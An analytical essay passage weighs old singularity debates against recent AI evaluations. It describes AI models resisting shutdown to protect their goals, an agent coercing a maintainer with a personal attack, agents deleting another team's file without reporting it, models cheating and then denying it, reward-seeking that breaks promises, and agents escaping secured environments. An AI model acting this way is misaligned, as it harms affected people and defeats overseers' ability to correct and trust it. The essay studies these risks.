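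METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has tried to measure the gap that Knapp said nobody could quantify. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks and defined a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with 50% success. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

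*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities AI research requires were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed that the length of tasks leading models could complete was doubling every four months. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities were still growing exponentially.

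In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people really need for the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, turning a horizon of 10 hours into about 4 or about 23.

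The discrepancy is larger for ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam tested estimates derived from a separate index of model ability, so his comparison does not refute METR's measurements on its own tasks. But it suggests that success on tidy tasks is a poor guide to success on messy ones, and that Knapp's complaint about measurement has held up better than his expectations about AI.

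Judgment is one area where the models still lag. Newsroom America reported that METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The models lag partly because of how they are trained. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, works well in mathematics and coding because a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a new research direction, where success may take years to recognise.

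The models' failures on questions that most people find easy are more surprising. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 544 such questions, in groups of four closely related ones. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants.

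Chance accounts for some of that fall. If errors are random, anyone who is right 97% of the time will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. The researchers also built each group from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so the exam overstates how often models fail easy questions in general. Even so, the failures are strange for systems this capable. Kelly and colleagues list among recent AI achievements a gold-medal performance at the world finals of the ICPC, a programming contest for university students. No student capable of that would have trouble with the mugs.

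This looks much like the difference in kind that Knapp saw between people and octopuses. It also fits Anissimov's comparison with flight, since an airliner can cross oceans but can't land on a branch as a bird can. Both men could therefore cite the evidence in their favor. But Knapp had offered the difference as a reason to doubt that people could work around their ignorance of the mind, and engineers have done so over a very wide range of work.

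The embodiment argument also gets a little support. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on the exam, and more time to reason helped the models far less with these than with text. We would expect roughly this result if systems that learned largely from writing had missed something people learn by moving among objects. But Kelly and colleagues tested only single questions, with no robots for comparison, and better training on pictures might fix the problem even if the machine had no body.

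## Would a machine of that kind threaten people?

Anissimov thought a machine that could match people at most kinds of work would probably harm them unless its builders took great care. He had said so in a blog post five months before his argument with Stross. Munkittrick (2011), in *Why I'm Not Afraid of the Singularity*, a reply on Discover magazine's website, gives the post's title as "Yes, The Singularity is the Single Biggest Threat to Humanity". The post was online by 18 January 2011, when Khan (2011) linked to it in *Around the Web*. The "Yes" suggests that Anissimov was answering somebody, but the bloggers who quoted him did not say whom.

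Munkittrick and Futurismic's *How I learned to stop worrying and love the Singularity* quoted enough of the post to reconstruct the reasoning:

1. An advanced AI could copy itself onto other computers, work around the clock, improve its own design and invent technologies that reproduce themselves.
2. It would have no automatic reason to be friendly. People consider one another's preferences because human minds happen to work that way, and a different kind of mind need not.
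3. People can live only in narrow conditions. Altering the atmosphere, or changing surface temperatures by more than a few dozen degrees, would kill us.
4. A powerful AI could therefore destroy us by accident while it pursued some other goal.
5. So its builders must give it human-friendly goals from the start. This is difficult, but the likely alternative is extinction.

Anissimov compared the danger to what people do to other species. We probably drive thousands of them extinct every year, mostly without meaning to.

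The second step is the most convincing, and it doesn't require the machine to be malicious. But extinction follows only if the machine also has the powers in the first step. An indifferent AI with little power would be a nuisance. So the sceptics disputed either the powers or the idea that a machine would have dangerous goals at all.

### Hands and off switches

Munkittrick asked how an AI would remove the atmosphere. Skynet, the military AI in the *Terminator* films, is dangerous because people connect it to nuclear weapons and robot soldiers, and he argued that a closed network would have contained it. Even an AI that escaped would need people to do its physical work, and launching nuclear missiles would destroy the infrastructure that powered it. He thought it preposterous that scientists would be tricked by a machine they had helped to program.

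The need for human labour is a real obstacle to a sudden catastrophe, though it shrinks as factories automate. An AI could also pay people to do the work without telling them what it is for. Munkittrick's closed network now looks like a weaker obstacle. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal environments.

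Greg Fish, who wrote software and the blog World of Weird Things, criticised Anissimov on the same day as Munkittrick. His *waiting for our post-singularity robot overlords* (2011) did not name the post it discussed, but it may well have been the same one. Anissimov had written that humans eliminated the "lesser" hominids on their way to dominating the planet. Fish answered that modern humans had outcompeted the Neanderthals and interbred with them, and that the Neanderthals were clever hunters too. His correction of the history is right but not very reassuring, since the Neanderthals still disappeared.

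Fish also complained that definitions of superhuman intelligence always seemed to mean doing what people do, only faster. Someone who solves a puzzle in half the time is not twice as clever. That is a fair point about the word "intelligence", but a large enough speed advantage would matter in any contest between people and machines.

Fish mainly objected to a passage by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro that Anissimov had quoted. Omohundro claimed that even a chess-playing robot, unless its designers were very careful, would resist being turned off, break into other machines, copy itself and gather resources regardless of anyone's safety. Fish called this a "berserker drone". He explained that a robot's learned behaviour runs in application software, which reaches the hardware only through the operating system. The software would have no information about the low-level power settings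 unless a programmer included instructions for finding them. Fish concluded that the off switch would work, and said he would be more afraid of a programmer who disabled it than of the robot.

A commenter whom Fish called Michael, evidently Anissimov, asked whether AIs would never become independent agents, "not in a million years". Fish replied that such a machine would not build itself, so a human would have to. When Michael said that he and his friends would build it, Fish asked what technology they would use and what the machine's original goal would be. Anyone predicting such a machine soon should answer those questions, but Michael had asked only whether it was possible.

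### A harmless goal

Omohundro's argument does not require anyone to program the robot to survive. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he reduces it to the observation that a robot can't play good chess while it is turned off.

Suppose a robot earns one point for every game it wins and chooses whatever plan should earn the most points. It wins 10 games a day and could run for another 100 days, earning 1,000 points. Its owner intends to switch it off tomorrow, after 10 more wins. If the robot can block the switch by giving up one day of play, it can expect 990 points instead of 10, so it blocks the switch. Suppose also that a second computer would raise its winnings to 12 games a day. The robot would then earn more points over the 100 days even if it spent 16 of them getting the computer.

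The calculation doesn't include fear, greed or dislike of the owner. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), on Omohundro's website, extends the reasoning to money and to copies of the robot. The robot could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors. If its copies are in different places, the loss of one matters less. The robot would usually still protect itself, because it can be surer of its own commitment to chess than of theirs.

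The calculation assumes that the robot knows about the switch, understands what it does, can interfere with it, and has winning as its only goal. Fish was right about ordinary chess programs, which evaluate only moves on a board. But Omohundro's claim was about a machine that also makes plans about the world around the board, so Fish's objection does not refute it.

The designers could also make the robot lose 2,000 points for interfering with the switch, and it would then leave the switch alone. But they would have to think of that penalty, and then of others for theft, deception and anything else a clever chess-playing robot might try. Anissimov had this difficulty in mind when he said that common-sense morality is more complicated than it looks.

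Some goals give little reason for such behaviour. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI that aims to use as few resources as possible, or to be as unintelligent as possible. A robot with the goal of winning a single game this evening would also gain much less from a second computer. So Omohundro's conclusion holds for a great many goals but not all, and it describes a motive that a weak machine might be unable to act on.

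Omohundro had expected his audiences to start discussing safer designs, but he recalled that some people stood up red in the face and screamed. Munkittrick accepted half of the argument while trying to refute Anissimov, since he thought self-preservation should be a basic feature of any real AI. He found this comforting because a machine trying to survive would not blow up its own power supply. That reassurance would no longer apply once the machine did not need people to run the power stations.

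An incident with an AI agent shows how a harmless goal can bring a machine into conflict with a person. The agent submitted code to matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts, and a human maintainer rejected it. According to Anthropic (2026), the agent then published a personal attack on him to coerce him into changing his mind. This is a single case, and nobody was trying to switch the agent off, but the agent treated the maintainer as an obstacle to its goal.

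### A servant whose self is its owner

Stross had a design that might avoid all this. He had used it in *Rule 34* and credited the idea to Karl Schroeder, another science fiction writer. On this view, consciousness is a way of modelling what is going on inside a body, normally one's own, but some people with brain damage project their sense of identity onto an outside object. If engineers could point a machine's sense of self at its user, the machine would perceive the user's needs as its own and have no separate self to compete with them.

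Stross accepted that such a machine might endanger its user by accident. But he thought it was no more likely to attack its user deliberately than a person is to attack himself. He also thought it was no more likely to try to raise its own intelligence than your right hand is to grow a motorcycle and ride off. This reasoning underlies the "serving hand" in his forecast. He added that we would risk disaster only "if we harbour self-destructive impulses".

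The comparison with a hand is misleading because a hand has no goals, whereas Stross's machine has its user's goals. If the user is dying of a disease that no doctor can cure, a machine that feels this as its own problem has an excellent reason to become more intelligent and to get hold of a laboratory. Because it is entirely devoted to one person, it also has no reason to be considerate to anyone else. It could be very dangerous to other people, particularly if its user is a criminal.

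Stross was also closer to Anissimov here than either acknowledged. He described a way of building concern for a human being into an AI, which is an attempt at Friendly AI, though for one human at a time. He did not claim that an AI would be safe whatever its builders did.

Knapp doubted more generally that AI would be independent and well-rounded enough to improve itself. According to IEET, he also thought it would lack motives of its own, but people like Anissimov, who wanted self-improving machines, could supply those. The machine wouldn't have to be well-rounded either, since it could be an excellent AI researcher and still be bad at housework. Knapp's doubt about independence is harder to dismiss, because people can refuse a machine that stops for permission at each stage.

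IEET placed Ben Goertzel on Anissimov's side, and Anissimov applauded him for scolding Knapp, but Goertzel was on his side for only part of the dispute. Goertzel defended the feasibility of general AI and argued that it need not work or develop as human intelligence does. But in October 2010 he had published a blog post rejecting what he called the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea", that building advanced AI without first making it provably safe would very probably end the human race. He agreed that there was a risk but thought disaster less likely than the institute did, partly because engineers would design and teach an AI instead of picking a mind at random from all possible minds. He also expected people to learn more about AI ethics from experiments with early systems than from theory alone.

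### What training has done to the models' motives

In reinforcement learning, an automated grader often assigns the rewards. This training might produce a model that does what its developers intend, or one that does whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two models behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other implied the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to choose between finishing the work and keeping a promise to a supervisor. The researchers taught these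 beliefs through training because a model that read them in its instructions might disbelieve them or realise it was taking a test.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. An earlier version broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version the figures were 87% and 9%, so the difference had grown from 16 percentage points to 78. The trend was similar, on average, in 14 coding tests of minor style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. The models' preferences changed much less over the run when the documents set users against the developers, with no grader involved.

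The results come from one company's model without its usual safety training, and the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. The researchers did not try to find out whether the models valued a high score for its own sake or as a means to something else. Even so, Knapp's expectation that machines would have no motives of their own looks doubtful, because training gave these models a fairly consistent aim that their developers had not chosen.

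A model that tries to please whoever grades its work is still something like Stross's solicitous servant, but it serves the grader instead of the user, and its aim is hardly the one in Anissimov's post. Højmark and colleagues point to the danger of a mistaken or absent grader. A mistaken grader rewards work that looks right even when it is wrong, and a model with no grader to please has nothing to keep it close to what its developers wanted.

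Cheating by AI agents is easier to observe than their motives. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which records how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. In one scenario, a user asked an agent to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

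OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0%. Differences this large, even within one company, suggest that cheating depends heavily on how developers build and train a model. That supports Anissimov's claim that good behaviour is not automatic. It also gives some support to Goertzel, who expected people to make progress by working with real systems.

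However, a model may score low because it is honest or because it is good at recognising tests. Højmark and colleagues give an example of a model that reasoned it should follow the users' wishes because graders would reward that.

Tests by AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, produced less flattering results for OpenAI and Anthropic, though with older models. Each model had to find a hidden piece of text in a computer security exercise while staying within set limits. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its 475 runs and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1% of its 475, and most of the models would not admit it afterwards. AISI's use of "cheating" does not necessarily imply an intention to deceive. It warns that more capable models could cheat in unforeseen ways or work harder to hide their cheating.

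These are mostly small offences, and none of the tests put an agent in a position to threaten humanity. But the offences do undermine Fish's assurance that a machine will not work against its users unless a programmer has told it how, since no programmer wrote instructions for deleting the other team's file.

### Can a machine keep making itself cleverer?

Anissimov's extinction scenario also depends on an AI becoming enormously more capable than people, which Hanson had doubted in *The Betterness Explosion* on Overcoming Bias. He asked readers to imagine someone who discovers a grand theory of "betterness" and uses it to become healthier, richer and better organised. The discoverer then uses these gains to improve the theory, and eventually becomes so much better than everyone else that he can take over the world. In this scenario, people would obviously want the discoverer to be very nice.

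Hanson thought the story silly because betterness is not one thing that a theory could be about. He argued that "intelligence" similarly covers many useful abilities, so making something broadly smarter means improving most of them, which usually can't be done quickly. He allowed an exception for removing something that had been holding all the abilities back, as when a drugged person sobers up. He did not call an intelligence explosion impossible, and he accepted that the world might one day improve its mental abilities faster than before. But he wanted clearer signs that a powerful general theory existed before he took the fear seriously.

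This is a good argument against the idea that a lone genius could find the secret of thought and lose control of the result within a week. It has held up less well as an argument about general methods, because training larger networks on more data has improved translation, programming and mathematics together, without a separate theory for each. But that progress took years, many researchers and enormous computing power, which is closer to the broad growth Hanson expected than to the explosion he mocked.

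In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants that machines may approach human intelligence but asks whether their intelligence would keep growing fast enough for a singularity. Thorstad points out that even if it doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take 20 years. Many believers in the singularity assume much faster growth. In a model by Nick Bostrom, whose simulation argument Stross had discussed, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Thorstad compares such forecasts with a 1960 model that predicted an infinite world population by 2026, though population growth later slowed.

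He expects AI research to slow down because researchers solve the easy problems first, just as people fishing in a pond catch the easy fish first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it yielded less than one. Computer chips kept doubling in capacity about every two years, but the productivity of the research behind them fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014, and companies made up the difference with far more money and labour.

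An intelligence explosion could still happen if discoveries became harder, because a cleverer AI would also work faster. Suppose that each doubling of its ability doubles the speed of its research, and that the first doubling takes 12 months. If each doubling requires 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes 9 months and the third less than 7. If each requires three times as much work, the second takes 18 months and the third 27. The doublings speed up only if each requires less than twice as much work as the last.

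By this test, Thorstad's example of computer chips is less discouraging than it seems. At one doubling every two years, there were about 21 doublings from 1971 to 2014, so an eighteenfold fall in productivity means each took only about 15% more research than the one before. The weak point is the assumption that a machine with twice the ability does research twice as fast, because a chip designer still has to wait for the factory, and an AI researcher for experiments that take weeks of computing time.

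AI research itself now provides some evidence. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that AI is already speeding up one lab's research. The update's authors all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow its development. This is the kind of sign Hanson asked for, and it makes it hard to keep doubting, as Knapp did, that AI could help to improve itself. But Thorstad could accept the estimate and keep most of his argument. If AI makes a lab's research 50% faster and the gain stays at 50%, the lab reaches the same discoveries sooner, but there is no explosion. An explosion requires the speed-up to keep growing faster than the remaining problems get harder, and a single estimate for one lab cannot show whether that will happen.
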